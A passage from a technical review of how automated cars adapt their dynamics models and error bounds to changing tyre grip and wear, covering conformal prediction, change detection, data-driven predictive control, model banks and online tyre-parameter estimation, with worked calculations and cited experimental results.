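The proof is short. Over T steps, α(t) changes by η times the difference between the expected and the actual number of misses. It can never fall below −η, because at a negative level the region includes everything and a miss is impossible. For the opposite reason, it can't rise above 1 + η. The observed miss rate therefore satisfies

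|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + η) / (η T)

With α(1) = 0.1, the right-hand side is 91/T. The gap is therefore at most 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps (50 seconds at 20 steps a second) and 0.91 points after 10,000 steps (just over eight minutes). This bound holds for any sequence of conditions, including sudden ice.

But it does not guarantee a usable region. Twelve misses in a row, which take 0.6 seconds, push α(t) from 0.1 to below zero. The region then has no limits, so no plan can be safe for everything inside it.

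A larger η adapts faster but makes the region swing between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 for a test on daily stock prices, in which they predicted volatility and measured coverage over two-year periods. A fixed level clearly failed for four of the 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed within chance variation of 90%. Unlike the vehicle simulations, this test used real changes at their natural pace. However, a stock's volatility becomes known every day, while a car may go months without measuring how its tyres behave at four degrees.

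MPC also needs a bound that holds over its whole horizon, but it can check that bound only after the horizon has passed. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) solves this problem by keeping a separate threshold for each step of the horizon and updating the thresholds in turn. The score is the largest change in the vehicle's state not accounted for by the model over any part of the last horizon.

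In a simulation, a quadcopter flew in changing wind with a neural network that adapted during the flight and a conformal error bound meant to hold at least 90% of the time. The bound held 98.77% of the time, and the quadcopter flew through a narrow gap between obstacles. A bound from a disturbance observer, an older method that estimates the unexplained force directly, held only 50% of the time, and the quadcopter crashed. With the network frozen, the conformal bound still held 94.0% of the time, but the model was less accurate and the bound was too wide for the quadcopter to pass through the gap.

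Because the wind changed continuously, this tests drift better than a single jump would. But the task lasted only five seconds, or about 100 steps split among ten thresholds, so each threshold was updated only about ten times. The long-run guarantee guarantees almost nothing after so few updates, and the high coverage probably comes from the method's cautious conversion of scores to bounds. That conversion assumes a limit on how fast the unexplained force can change. Tyre wear is slow enough to stay well within such a limit, but at the edge of an icy patch the force changes too quickly.

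Coverage was also too low at the start of the obstacle-avoidance experiments in *Neural Barriers* (2026), but it converged later.

### Misses that cluster in bends

Suppose an error bound guarantees a long-run miss rate of 10%, and hard cornering makes up 10% of a car's driving. The bound could fail in every hard corner and nowhere else and still meet the guarantee. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) argues that a correct long-run rate does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time or informative prediction regions. A repeating cycle of nine unlimited regions and one empty region would also meet the guarantee.

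The adaptive update can even make this more likely. On a straight road the errors are small, and ten seconds without a miss raise α(t) by 0.2, so a bound that started at 90% is down to 70% when the car reaches the next bend. The update after a miss is also the same size whether the car was a centimetre outside the region or a metre.

Ideally, the bound would hold 90% of the time in every situation. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no method can achieve this from finite data without using regions of unlimited size. A compromise is to divide the situations into groups and calibrate the bound separately for each group.

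In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) apply this to a research vehicle with four independently steered and driven wheels. They simulated 33,300 manoeuvres on road shapes measured in Braunschweig, many with weakened or failed steering and motors. Their network uses the planned manoeuvre and the state of the hardware to predict how far the vehicle will stray sideways, so the vehicle can reject manoeuvres that need more than the available 0.675 m. Each fault stayed constant during a run and affected the actuators, not the tyres, but the same grouping could separate gentle bends from sharp ones.

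Groups with few measurements are difficult to bound. A 90% bound needs at least nine measurements in each group and a 99% bound needs at least 99, or else the region is unlimited. If the car runs a separate adaptive update for hard cornering, and corners hard 1% of the time, it needs about 14 hours of driving to collect the 10,000 steps that bring the guaranteed gap below one percentage point. A gentle driver would need longer, and the tyres might wear out before the car collects enough steps.

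Marques and Berenson form groups from the vehicle's speed, its command and a camera image of the ground ahead. A car could then use a wider bound on an icy road it has never driven, provided its calibration data include some ice. Marques and Berenson assume that a given surface is equally slippery during calibration and use, but tread wear changes the grip without changing the image.

Other methods are meant to shorten the periods of poor coverage. The method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) keeps coverage close to the target over any local stretch of time, and the one in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) is meant to recover faster after a change. Both should help when a road stays wet for an afternoon. But a two-second bend has only 40 steps, so the error bounds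 could fail at four steps around its sharpest point and still have 90% coverage.

### Detecting a change

An adaptive bound widens without any warning that something is wrong. To raise an alarm, a car can add up its prediction errors in a cumulative sum, a test that factories have long used to monitor quality. If e(t) is the amount by which measured grip falls short of the prediction, then

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − κ)

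and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h. The tolerance, κ, stops small errors from adding up.

Take ten readings of μ a second with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, and set κ = 0.05 and h = 1.5. A standard approximation gives these average times to an alarm:

| Constant shortfall in μ | Time to alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 s |
| 0.1 | 3 s |
| 0.04 | Under 2 minutes |
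| 0.02 | 2.5 hours |
| None | 580 hours |

Without noise, the last three rows would all read "never". A shortfall of 0.04 lowers the sum by 0.01 at every step, and the sum cannot go below zero, so drift below the tolerance never raises an alarm by itself. The alarms in those rows come from chance runs of low readings. The times also assume that noise is independent between readings. If temperature or load shifts a whole drive's readings together, false alarms become more frequent, and raising κ to prevent them lets more wear go unnoticed.

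A model that adapts hides gradual wear even more effectively. The 3.8-hour average in the earlier example lags behind tyre wear by only about 0.0002, so its errors never come near the tolerance. The estimate stays accurate, but the owner gets no warning that the tyres are worn out. A second test could compare the readings with a frozen model from when the tyres were new. Wear of 0.1 over 1,000 hours would exceed the tolerance within 500 hours, provided that the car corners hard enough to measure μ.

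After an alarm, the controller can stop relying on its model. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) applies this approach to a simulated car that uses an ensemble to predict where pedestrians will walk. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold for the spread of the ensemble's predictions. When the spread exceeds it, the car ignores the predictions and avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at top speed. The car avoided all collisions, even with pedestrians who ran straight at it. The equivalent for tyres would be to plan for the lowest grip in the range. However, the method addresses only covariate shift, and the spread of an ensemble trained on new tyres might not increase on worn ones.

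False alarms limit how drastic the response can be. Contreras and colleagues calculate that a detector calibrated for a 10% false alarm rate may have an actual rate of up to 12%, depending on which data were in the calibration set. At ten checks a second, either rate means about one false alarm every second, so the car cannot stop at every alarm. Slowing down and leaving a longer gap disrupt the journey little, and a short probe of the tyres could then confirm the change. Reuter and colleagues also provide for a minimal risk manoeuvre, which stops the vehicle in its lane. That makes sense after a steering failure but would be a dangerous response to worn tread on a motorway, where a lower speed and a visit to a garage are enough.

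The UN rules for automated lane keeping systems, in the copy published by Lexploria, a legal research service, require the manufacturer to have a process for managing the system's safety and continued compliance over its lifetime. An error bound calibrated once on new tyres would contribute little to that process. The manufacturer could check whether the bound still holds by tracking miss rates from cars in use, sorted by tyre age and by how hard the cars were cornering.

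## Inferring the current conditions from recent motion

An error bound that widens on worn tyres makes a car more cautious, but it doesn't make the dynamics model's predictions more accurate. One way to improve them is to give the model a short record of recent driving as an extra input. If the car has just turned less than usual for the steering it applied, the model can predict less force in the next bend. The model's weights stay fixed while driving, so its training data must already include driving with both good and poor grip. Researchers call this implicit adaptation because the model never has to estimate μ.

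### How a fixed model can adapt

Let h be the record of recent states and commands. The best prediction is then an average over the hidden conditions θ, as before, but with weights that depend on h:

p(y | x, h) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | x, h) dθ

Suppose 10% of the hard cornering in the training data took place on worn tyres in the wet, with μ = 0.7 and an unchanged cornering stiffness, and the rest at μ = 0.9. At a slip angle of four degrees the tyre produces 2,750 N in the first condition and 3,400 N in the second. At three degrees it produces about 2,620 N and 3,125 N. If force readings have a noise standard deviation of 200 N, Bayes' rule gives these predictions:

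| Recent driving | Probability of poor grip | Predicted force at four degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 10% | 3,335 N |
| One reading of 2,620 N at three degrees | 73% | 2,930 N |
| Two such readings | 98% | 2,760 N |

A neural network trained to minimise squared error on many such drives will approximate these averages without calculating any probabilities. Its predictions will also reflect how common each condition was in the training data. If poor grip made up only 1% of the hard cornering, one low reading would lower the prediction from about 3,390 N to 3,270 N, so the network would be slow to react to rare conditions.

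Nathan Spielberg and colleagues at Stanford University built an early version of this approach for real cars. In *Neural network vehicle models for high-performance automated driving* (2019), they gave a network a short sequence of past states and commands. The network performed better than a physical model when each was used in the same controller on an experimental car. After training on data from both dry roads and snow, it made suitable predictions for either surface without a separate friction estimate. In 2022 they used a similar network in a model predictive controller for roads of unknown friction.

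Dry asphalt and snow are easy to tell apart because the tyre curve has a lower initial slope on snow, and this shows even in mild steering. Telling worn tyres from new ones on a wet road may require hard cornering.

A network whose input covers only the last second or two has no record of how the tyres wore, so swapping tyres is a fair test of it, as it is for a robust controller. But the test should include a long straight before the first bend, because a car that weaves from the start gives the network evidence about the tyres that a commuter's car would not.

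### Predicting from recorded drives

Data-driven predictive control does without a trained network or a vehicle model and predicts by combining recordings directly. Beerwerth and colleagues tested whether it can cope with changes in grip when the recordings come from several friction levels and carry no labels. Each prediction takes four steps:

1. Cut the recordings into short, overlapping stretches, each with a past part and a future part.
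2. Select the stretches that most resemble the car's recent motion and the path it should follow next.
3. Give each stretch a weight, so that the weighted sum of the past parts nearly reproduces the car's recent motion and the weighted sum of the future commands equals the planned commands. The weights must add up to 1.
4. Apply the same weights to the recorded future motion to get the prediction.

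In a linear system, any such sum of recorded motions is itself a possible motion. A car is not linear, so the method works only approximately and only among similar stretches, which is why it needs the second step. The controller optimises the weights and the commands together. For a given set of commands, and ignoring the tracking cost and limits on the motion, the weights g minimise

λ_g (sum of g_j²) + λ_σ (mismatch with recent motion)²

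where λ_g and λ_σ are constants that set the balance between small weights and a close match.

The method favours recordings made at the current grip because it penalises large weights. Suppose it has to match only yaw rate, the car has just turned at 0.4 rad/s on a grippy road, and no recording from a slippery road exceeds 0.2 rad/s. A grippy recording at 0.4 rad/s needs a weight of 1, which gives a penalty of 1. To reach 0.4 rad/s from slippery recordings, the method would have to give a weight of 2 to one at 0.2 rad/s and −1 to one of straight driving, which gives a penalty of 5.

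It is easier to reproduce a sluggish car's motion by combining recordings from grippy roads than to reproduce a responsive car's motion from slippery-road recordings. For example, if the car has just turned at 0.2 rad/s on a slippery road, half of a recorded turn on a grippy road plus half of a recorded straight drive gives the same yaw rate, with a penalty of only 0.5.

Beerwerth and colleagues call recordings made at the current friction level matched, those from another level mismatched, and a combination of the two pooled. They expect pooled data to behave in one of three ways:

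- **Separation.** The recent motion reveals the grip. Mismatched recordings would need large weights to reproduce it, so matched ones dominate the prediction. Some influence of the mismatched recordings remains, because the penalty never excludes them completely.
- **Benign mixing.** On straights and in gentle bends, the car moves in the same way at either friction level. The method mixes both kinds of recording, but this does no harm.
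- **Misattribution.** The recent motion fits both kinds of recording, but the coming manoeuvre would turn out differently at each friction level. This happens at the start of a bend or just after the grip has changed, and the mixed prediction is then wrong.

Worn tyres do little harm to a controller's predictions during months of motorway driving. When the car has to swerve in the rain, the controller immediately attributes the car's motion to the wrong cause, and its predictions stay poor until the swerve itself has produced enough evidence to correct them.

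### What pooling costs

For the first test, Beerwerth and colleagues simulated a full-size car for 1,000 seconds at μ = 0.5 and another 1,000 at μ = 1.1, much of it close to the limit of grip. They kept 20% of the data for checking one-second predictions of the car's position. The median errors were:

| Recordings used | Error at μ = 0.5 | Error at μ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 12.7 cm | 23.6 cm |
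| Pooled | 18.8 cm | 24.6 cm |
| Mismatched | 42.5 cm | 51.7 cm |

The error with pooled data was at most 1.5 times the error with matched data, compared with 2.2 to 3.4 times for mismatched data. Pooling increased the error more on the slippery surface, as the yaw-rate example would suggest. The selection step did little to separate the data, since only 55% of the selected stretches were matched. Most of the separation came from the penalty on the weights, which raised the matched share of the prediction to 83% at μ = 0.5 and 92% at μ = 1.1.

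The next test used a simulated racetrack with zones at μ = 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, although the recordings still came only from 0.5 and 1.1. With pooled data, the car's median distance from the racing line over the whole lap was 13.7 cm, compared with 13.3 cm for a nonlinear MPC with a physical model. Beerwerth and colleagues gave that model the simulator's true parameters except for the tyres, where they used the average of values fitted at low and high grip. Pooled recordings can therefore match a good fixed model, but the test did not compare them with a controller that estimates friction.

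To measure how well the method separated the two surfaces, they calculated which mixture of the low-grip and high-grip predictions came closest to the pooled one. Where the choice between the two predictions mattered most, the pooled prediction corresponded to μ = 0.77 in the zone where the true value was 0.5, and to 0.96 where it was 1.1. The prediction in the slippery zone was therefore little better than an even mixture. A planner that set its speed using μ = 0.77 would enter the 50 m bend at 19.4 m/s, when the tyres could support only 15.7 m/s.

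Pooling also depends on having comparable recordings at each friction level. Beerwerth and colleagues drove the same manoeuvres on both surfaces, so the two sets of recordings were similar in number and variety. An ordinary car would record far more dry driving than hard cornering on worn tyres in the rain. The range of speeds in the recordings also matters. On a simulated Nürburgring, a track absent from the recordings, the controller completed its laps when its speed was capped at 20 m/s. Without the cap, 68% of the planned speeds were higher than any in the recordings, and the controller failed.

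### Small cars and a misleading success

In physical tests, Beerwerth and colleagues ran 1:18-scale cars on rubber tyres for high grip and covered the same tyres with a smooth film for low grip. Each controller drove three runs of five laps at each grip level. On the film-covered tyres, the median distance from the racing line was 1.5 cm with matched data, 1.6 cm with pooled data and 3.0 cm with mismatched data. The order reversed on the bare rubber tyres, where the median was 1.1 cm with matched data, 0.9 cm with pooled data and 0.7 cm with mismatched data.

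Mismatched recordings did not make the car better at handling rubber tyres. With those recordings, it drove about 5% slower, and most of the difference in tracking arose on nearly straight parts of the track, where grip hardly matters. Its one-step predictions there were also slightly more accurate than with matched recordings, with errors of 1.47 mm against 1.56 mm.

On the simulated racetrack, mismatched recordings gave the worst predictions in the slippery zone but also the best tracking. All the controllers that used recordings tended to cut two sharp corners. With recordings from the grippy surface, the controller overestimated how far the car would move towards the inside, so it steered in less. This partly offset the corner cutting and happened to keep the car closer to the line. In the grippy zone, the mismatched recordings made the controller underestimate the grip, and tracking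 got worse.

Low tracking error alone is poor evidence that a controller has detected worn tyres. The error may be low because the controller slowed down, or because two faults cancelled out on that particular track. Prediction errors in hard corners, compared at equal speeds, are a better measure.

None of these tests included gradual change. In the simulation, friction jumped between zones, and each small car kept the same tyres throughout a run. The μ = 0.8 zone was the closest test to a half-worn tyre, because no recording matched its friction level. In that zone, the median tracking errors of the pooled and physical models were within 3.3 cm of each other. But worn tyres can combine lower peak friction on wet roads with higher stiffness, and a mixture of recordings that differ only in μ may not reproduce that combination.

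### Weighting models trained at different grip levels

Nagy and colleagues, in *Ensemble Gaussian processes for adaptive autonomous driving on multi-friction surfaces* (2023), keep the friction levels apart. They train one Gaussian process per level and adjust the weight of each while the car drives. With two models whose mean predictions are m₁ and m₂, the combined prediction is

w m₁ + (1 − w) m₂

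with w between 0 and 1. One simple way to set w is to choose the value that would have given the smallest error over the last second or so. If the models predict 3,400 N and 2,750 N at four degrees and the car measures about 3,010 N, the best w is 0.4.

The controller has to find only one number, w, which takes much less data than learning a new tyre curve. Adjusting w can represent grip between the two levels, but not below the lower one. On a straight road both models predict the same motion, so every w fits equally well. An engineer then has to decide whether w should keep its last value or return to a default, as with openpilot's stiffness estimate.

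A more flexible approach uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data and can take other information into account as it does so. In *One Model to Drift Them All* (2024), Djeumou and another team trained one on drives by different vehicles in different conditions. Given recent measurements, it generates parameters for a physical dynamics model, which an MPC then uses. A single diffusion model let a Toyota Supra and a Lexus LC 500 drift on different tyres and in varying road conditions. The diffusion model can represent several plausible tyres at once, whereas a plain average might not describe any of them. However, like the earlier drifting tests, these tests gave the model far more evidence than everyday driving would.

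### Choosing one model out of thousands

Another approach is to try a large number of tyres in parallel. AL-Sunni, Almubarak and colleagues (2025), in *LLA-MPC*, fill a bank with up to 20,000 copies of a single-track model, each with its own randomly drawn parameters. The controller repeats these steps:

1. Predict the car's present state with every model, from the previous state and command.
2. Calculate each model's squared error, and add up its errors over a short look-back window.
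3. Use the model with the smallest total in the MPC.
4. Calculate μ from that model's peak tyre forces, smooth it, and pick reference speeds to suit.

The method needs no training. Its estimate can switch to a very different tyre as soon as the data in the window support the change, whereas a filter with a single running estimate must change gradually. The fourth step also lowers the planned speeds when grip falls.

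In simulations of a car at 1:43 scale, AL-Sunni and colleagues compared this controller with one that always had the true parameters, and with the learning method of Kalaria and colleagues. Total times for three laps of one track, with a window of 0.2 seconds, were:

| Change in grip | True parameters | 20,000 models | 10,000 models | Kalaria and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 2% per second | 22.9 s | 23.3 s | 24.0 s | 24.2 s |
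| Drops by 40% after the first lap | 24.3 s | 24.7 s | 25.1 s | 25.8 s |
| Drops by 40% during the first lap | 27.0 s | 27.3 s | 27.8 s | Did not finish |

The bank's advantage was largest when grip dropped before the learning method had finished collecting its initial data. When grip fell steadily, most of the difference came from the first lap, and the learning method was within 1% of the bank on the next two. The bank's size also mattered. On a second track with steadily falling grip, a bank of 10,000 models took 20.4 seconds, compared with 18.8 for the learning method.

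The steady fall in μ, from 1 at a rate of 0.02 per second, was meant to represent tyre wear and similar changes in a race. It is about 700,000 times as fast as the earlier example of road wear, in which μ changes by 0.1 over 1,000 hours. Even so, μ changes by only 0.004 within one window, so the decline is slow relative to the motion the controller uses. The test is a reasonable check that the controller doesn't lag behind, but it gives little evidence about whether the controller could detect a much smaller change amid sensor noise.

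The bank of 20,000 models may be too coarse for that. AL-Sunni and colleagues vary eight parameters, and a regular grid with that many models would have only three or four values of each.

The vehicle model from these simulations did not work on hardware. Liao, AL-Sunni and Dolan (2026), in *LLA-MPC on Embedded Hardware*, replaced its tyre equations with a brush model and added wheel speed. They varied only four parameters across a bank of 5,000 models: the stiffness and friction coefficient (μ) of the front and rear tyres. That is equivalent to a grid with about eight values of each parameter, so neighbouring values of μ would be about 0.13 apart. A drop in μ of 0.1 over the life of a tyre would be smaller than that gap.

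Liao and colleagues tested their adaptive controller on a small F1TENTH racing car with slippery plastic tyres. They compared it with an MPC that used one fixed model, fitted to data from rubber tyres at normal speeds. At high speed on one surface, the fixed controller crashed on its third lap, while the adaptive one completed more than eight. On a course with several surfaces and a sudden step in height, the fixed controller completed one lap and the adaptive one more than six. The estimate of μ fell on slippery ground and rose on foam. These results convincingly show that a controller needs to adapt after a change of tyres, but a fixed model of the wrong tyres is a weak baseline, and Liao and colleagues did not test another adaptive method on the car.

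In a third test, with all the computing on board, the car completed a fast turn on an extremely slippery surface where the fixed controller crashed. The estimated cornering stiffness settled at the lowest value in the bank, and the true value may well have been lower. Choosing the best candidate does not reveal whether all the candidates are wrong. An engineer could treat an estimate stuck at the edge of the bank, or a large error in the best candidate, as a sign that the bank needs a wider range.

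Straight roads are also a problem for this method. It picks the model with the smallest total error, and on a straight thousands of models are almost tied, so sensor noise could determine which one is selected, although Liao and colleagues write that the method keeps its selection when the data are uninformative. They list giving less weight to uninformative moments as future work. The window in these tests was 60 steps at up to 40 steps a second, or at least 1.5 seconds. After a straight that lasts longer than the window, the car has to identify its worn tyres again.

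### What a camera can add

Recent motion only gives a controller information about road the car has already driven over, but a camera can show a wet or snowy surface before the tyres reach it. That early information could keep the controller from attributing a change to the wrong cause at the start of a bend, at least when the road has changed rather than the tyres or the vehicle.

Lupu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC-VFM*, combine images with recent motion. Their images pass through DINO, a large vision network trained on general photographs, which converts them into lists of numbers describing the ground. A smaller network takes these numbers and the vehicle's state, and produces several matrices Φ. The correction to the nominal model is

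(θ₁ Φ₁ + θ₂ Φ₂ + θ₃ Φ₃ + θ₄ Φ₄) × command

The controller continuously adjusts the four numbers θ using its prediction and tracking errors. These numbers act as the last layer of the network, so the method changes these few weights during driving and keeps the rest fixed.

The training procedure repeatedly picks a random stretch of driving, between 1.2 and 30 seconds long in the main experiment, and calculates the constant θ that fits it best. It then adjusts the small network to reduce the remaining error. Anything that changes within a stretch, such as a move from concrete to grass, has to be inferred from the camera images. θ can capture conditions that stay constant for the whole stretch, which by this reasoning should include tyre wear.

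Lupu and colleagues drove a tracked robot across two slopes at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, five times with each controller. An adaptive controller without the camera strayed from its path by 0.130 m on average, and the one with the camera by 0.061 m. Nearly all the improvement came on the second slope, where the soil slid. When a small car drove back and forth between concrete and grass, the camera-based part of the model switched at each boundary while θ hardly changed, as intended.

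Another experiment tested a fault that the camera couldn't see. The experimenters reduced the speed of the robot's right track by 70%, on and off in a three-second cycle, with no signal to the controller. The average error was 0.102 m without adaptation, 0.079 m with adaptation alone, and 0.070 m with adaptation and the camera together. Most of the gain came from the motion data. The fault was much larger and more abrupt than tyre wear, so the experiment shows that θ can compensate for hidden damage but not that it can follow a slow decline.

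Tyre wear also fits this scheme less well than a slow track does. A reduction in track speed has the same effect on every surface, whereas worn tread may reduce grip by a third in the wet and hardly at all in the dry. A θ that has settled during a dry month will be wrong when the camera detects rain. The network could allow for this if one of the matrices Φ were active mainly on wet roads and its θ kept a value from the last wet drive. Training it would require recordings of new and worn tyres on wet and dry roads, and Lupu and colleagues did not vary wear.

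Road-facing cameras can't see the tyre tread. A camera in the wheel arch or at a garage might measure tread depth, but depth alone doesn't determine grip, because different models of tyre lose different amounts of wet grip as they wear. A picture also wouldn't show how hard the rubber is. A camera is therefore more useful for detecting when wear will matter, such as on a wet road, than for measuring how much grip is left. Even the ground can be ambiguous in images. Lupu and colleagues note that sand looks the same whether it is shallow or deep.

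### Stating the friction to a world model

A controller with an estimate of μ could pass it to a world model that generates video of possible futures. This is useful only if the generated car moves as a real car would at that μ. VehDyn, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, comes close to testing this. Its simulated cars brake hard or change lanes on dry asphalt (μ = 0.85), wet asphalt (0.70), dry stone (0.60) and wet stone (0.50).

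Wang and colleagues recover the car's motion from each video and check that its horizontal acceleration does not exceed μg by more than 0.5 m/s². They also check that when two drives differ only in friction, speed or vehicle, the generated motion changes in the same direction as in the simulator.

A model can do well on either check and poorly on the other. CogVideoX 1.5, a general video model, stayed within the friction limit in 74% of frames, more than any other model, but its motion changed in the right direction in only 58% of comparisons, where guessing would score about 50%. A generated car that always brakes gently will stay within the limit on any surface without responding to grip. DrivingWorld's motion changed in the right direction in 71% of comparisons, close to the 72% measured for the simulator's own video. Epona stayed within the limit in 66% of frames during emergency braking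 but only about 30% during lane changes.

Training Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano on the benchmark's drives raised its share of correct changes from 58% to 65%, but its compliance with the friction limit fell from 60% to 59%.

These scores do not isolate the effect of friction, because the comparisons pool it with speed and vehicle type. It is also unclear whether the models received the friction coefficient, μ. According to an appendix, each model had it as an input, but the captioning rules allow only a description of the surface, and the list of model inputs includes no friction value. The path or pose given to the driving models already reflected how the simulated tyres behaved.

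A direct test would change only the stated friction coefficient μ and keep the opening image, speed and commands the same. The stopping distance from 20 m/s should grow from 24 m at μ = 0.85 to 41 m at μ = 0.50.

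## Updating the vehicle model while driving

A controller that infers grip from recent motion can recognise only conditions in its training data or its bank of models. Updating the model from new measurements removes this limit. The engineer then has to decide how much to update, from two tyre parameters to every weight of a neural network.

This choice affects how fast the model can follow a change. Suppose the model has p adjustable numbers and fits them to the last N readings by least squares. Noise then adds roughly pσ²/N to the squared error of its predictions, compared with σ²/N for a single number. If the lag is the same as in the earlier calculation, the expected squared error is

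pσ²/N + ρ²N²/4

and the best window is

N = (2pσ²/ρ²)^(1/3)

The window and the typical error both grow with the cube root of p. On the drying road, fitting one number required a window of 58 seconds. Fitting 80 would require about four minutes, and the typical error would be four times as large, even if the driving excited all 80 equally well. A model with too few adjustable numbers can't fit some changes, however much data is available. For example, if only D can change, the model can't fit a tyre whose stiffness has risen while its wet grip has fallen.

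### Re-estimating the tyre parameters

The smallest updates keep the physical equations and change only their parameters. *Interactive Semi-Parametric On-Track Learning for Vehicle Dynamics in Autonomous Racing* (2026) adapts the tyre parameters B, C and μ and the yaw inertia, each within a plausible range. It adapts the tyre parameters because they vary with wear and the track surface, and the yaw inertia because measuring it takes a special rig. Mass and axle positions stay fixed because engineers can get them from the axle loads and the car's geometry.

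Some controllers labelled "adaptive" don't update their tyre parameters. *CAPE* (Ali, Arrafi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for racing controllers, includes an adaptive MPC that changes only three drivetrain and resistance parameters, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its nominal value. It can't lower the friction coefficient μ in its model when the tyres are worn.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *AD-MPCC*, update seven numbers every 50 milliseconds: B, C and D for each axle, and the strength of the motor. For a track with several surfaces, their estimator uses only the last four transitions, or 0.2 seconds of driving. It looks for the parameters that minimise

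sum over τ = 1 to 4 of 0.6^τ × (prediction error τ steps ago)² + 0.1 × (distance from the nominal parameters)²

The first part gives the newest transition the most weight, so the estimate can change within a fraction of a second. The second part pulls the estimate towards the values for the normal road surface. This prevents wild estimates on straights, where the data contain almost no information about the tyre curve. But on worn tyres it would return the model to new-tyre values on every straight, and the car would start each bend with the wrong tyre curve.

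The pull towards the nominal value is also strong. When the rear tyres are saturated, an error of 0.1 in their D changes the car's sideways speed by only about 0.025 m/s in one step. By a rough calculation from sideways speed alone, four such transitions carry slightly less weight than the pull, so the estimate would stop less than halfway to the true value. The further evidence from changes in yaw rate would bring it closer.

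Nguyen and colleagues also adapt the controller's objective, which rewards progress along the track and penalises distance from the centreline, with no fixed reference speeds. The weights on these terms determine how aggressively the car drives. A small machine learning model sets the weights from the car's speed, track position and current tyre forces. Its training examples come from a slow optimisation that compares the results of different weights over five simulated seconds.

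In simulation, a full-size race car attempted one lap of the Oschersleben circuit, where the friction coefficient μ varied from 0.7 to 1.2 along the track. The controller that updated both the tyre parameters and the weights finished in 74.9 seconds. The others, which updated only the parameters, only the weights, or neither, all crashed on the first slippery stretch, where μ was 0.75.

This suggests that an accurate tyre model is not enough, but the fixed weights were a weak baseline even when the tyre model was right. On a uniform surface that matched the nominal parameters, adapting the weights cut the average lap from 75.6 to 64.1 seconds. A controller with better fixed weights and an updated model might have got through the slippery stretch. The tyre estimate also changed little there, with the rear D falling 6%, from 1.55 to about 1.45, while the road's friction was 38% below nominal.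 B and C changed too, so the model may have captured more of the lost grip than D alone indicates.

The friction in this test varied from place to place, as when a road car drives onto a wet patch. One lap gives no information about wear. The model that picks the weights also takes position on the track as an input, so it would probably need retraining for another road.

A race car's tyres warm up during a run, so experimenters can study a gradual change without simulating one. *Mission Performance* (2026) describes a race car that estimates its tyres' slip angles, sideways forces and loads while driving, and repeatedly fits the Magic Formula tyre model to these estimates. As the tyres warmed, the available grip rose, and the estimated peak coefficients settled at about 1.66 at the front and 1.76 at the rear.

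This experiment is valuable because few others on model updating have followed a tyre change at its natural pace, although the change was heating, which is much faster than wear. The fit started from an initial guess, so part of the change in its values may have come from convergence rather than from the tyres. The final values made the car turn less readily than the initial guess did, which the paper links to the tyres having covered more than 250 km. Separating the effects of wear and temperature would require a run on new tyres at the same temperature.

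### Pausing when the tyres saturate

Data from a sliding tyre can mislead an estimator whose equations describe only a gripping one. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, therefore add a monitor that decides when to learn. Their estimator uses the brush model, which has a convenient form if the unknowns are θ₁ = 1/(3μF_z) and θ₂ = 1/(27μ²F_z²):

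F = C_σ σ − C_σ² σ² θ₁ + C_σ³ σ³ θ₂

The force is now linear in the two unknowns, so ordinary least squares can estimate them. The method then works as follows:

1. Measure how steeply the rear tyres' lengthwise force rises with slip in a window of recent data.
2. If the slope is steep enough, update θ₁ and θ₂ by least squares, within limits that correspond to μ between 0.2 and 1.05.
3. If the slope is too flat, the tyres are close to saturation. Stop learning and move both unknowns part of the way towards their low-grip limits: θ ← γθ + (1 − γ)θ_max.
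4. Give the new tyre limits to the planner, which computes a new path and speed 50 times a second.

The third step is gradual because, if the estimated grip dropped all at once, the car's present speed might already violate the new limits, and the optimiser would have no solution. The estimate still falls quickly, because θ₁ is proportional to 1/μ. With γ = 0.9, for example, an estimate of 1.0 falls to 0.71 after one update, 0.57 after two and 0.29 after nine.

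A separate controller tracks the planned speed 200 times a second. Zhou and colleagues prove that the tracking error stays within 0.05 m/s even while the friction estimate is wrong, under assumptions similar to those of robust MPC. Their proof that the estimate becomes correct also assumes constant grip, enough excitation and no interruption by the monitor.

In their simulation, a car started at 12.4 m/s on a dry road with a friction estimate of μ = 1.0, and after 23 m reached a section where μ was 0.3. The rest of the 2.4 km track had friction values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. The adaptive controller finished in 153.2 seconds without leaving the lane. Controllers with μ fixed at 1.0 and 0.6 crashed within the first 262 m. One with μ fixed at 0.3 was safe but took 202.7 seconds, 32% longer than the adaptive controller. As in the Oschersleben test, friction changed with location, with sharp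 boundaries between surfaces. The monitor can therefore lower an optimistic estimate in time, at least in a simulator.

Gradual wear would cause a different problem, because the method treats the slip stiffness, C_σ, as known and constant. Suppose it assumes a stiffness of 15 times the load, μ is really 0.9, and the tyres are driving the car with 2% slip. If wear has made the tyres 10% stiffer, they produce more force than the equation predicts for μ = 0.9. Solving the equation for μ then gives 3.4, which the method would cap at 1.05. If low pressure had instead made the tyres 10% softer, the result would be 0.5. Small errors in stiffness can therefore cause large errors in estimated grip, and a steeper slope would never trigger the monitor. The method also assumes the same μ at both axles, although front tyres can wear twice as fast as rear ones.

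### Learning the tyre curves from scratch

Kalaria and colleagues avoid assumptions about stiffness by learning the whole curve of force against slip angle for each axle, on top of their nominal model without tyre slip. Each axle has a small network called an extreme learning machine. It has 40 hidden units whose input weights are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the 40 output weights. The complete procedure is:

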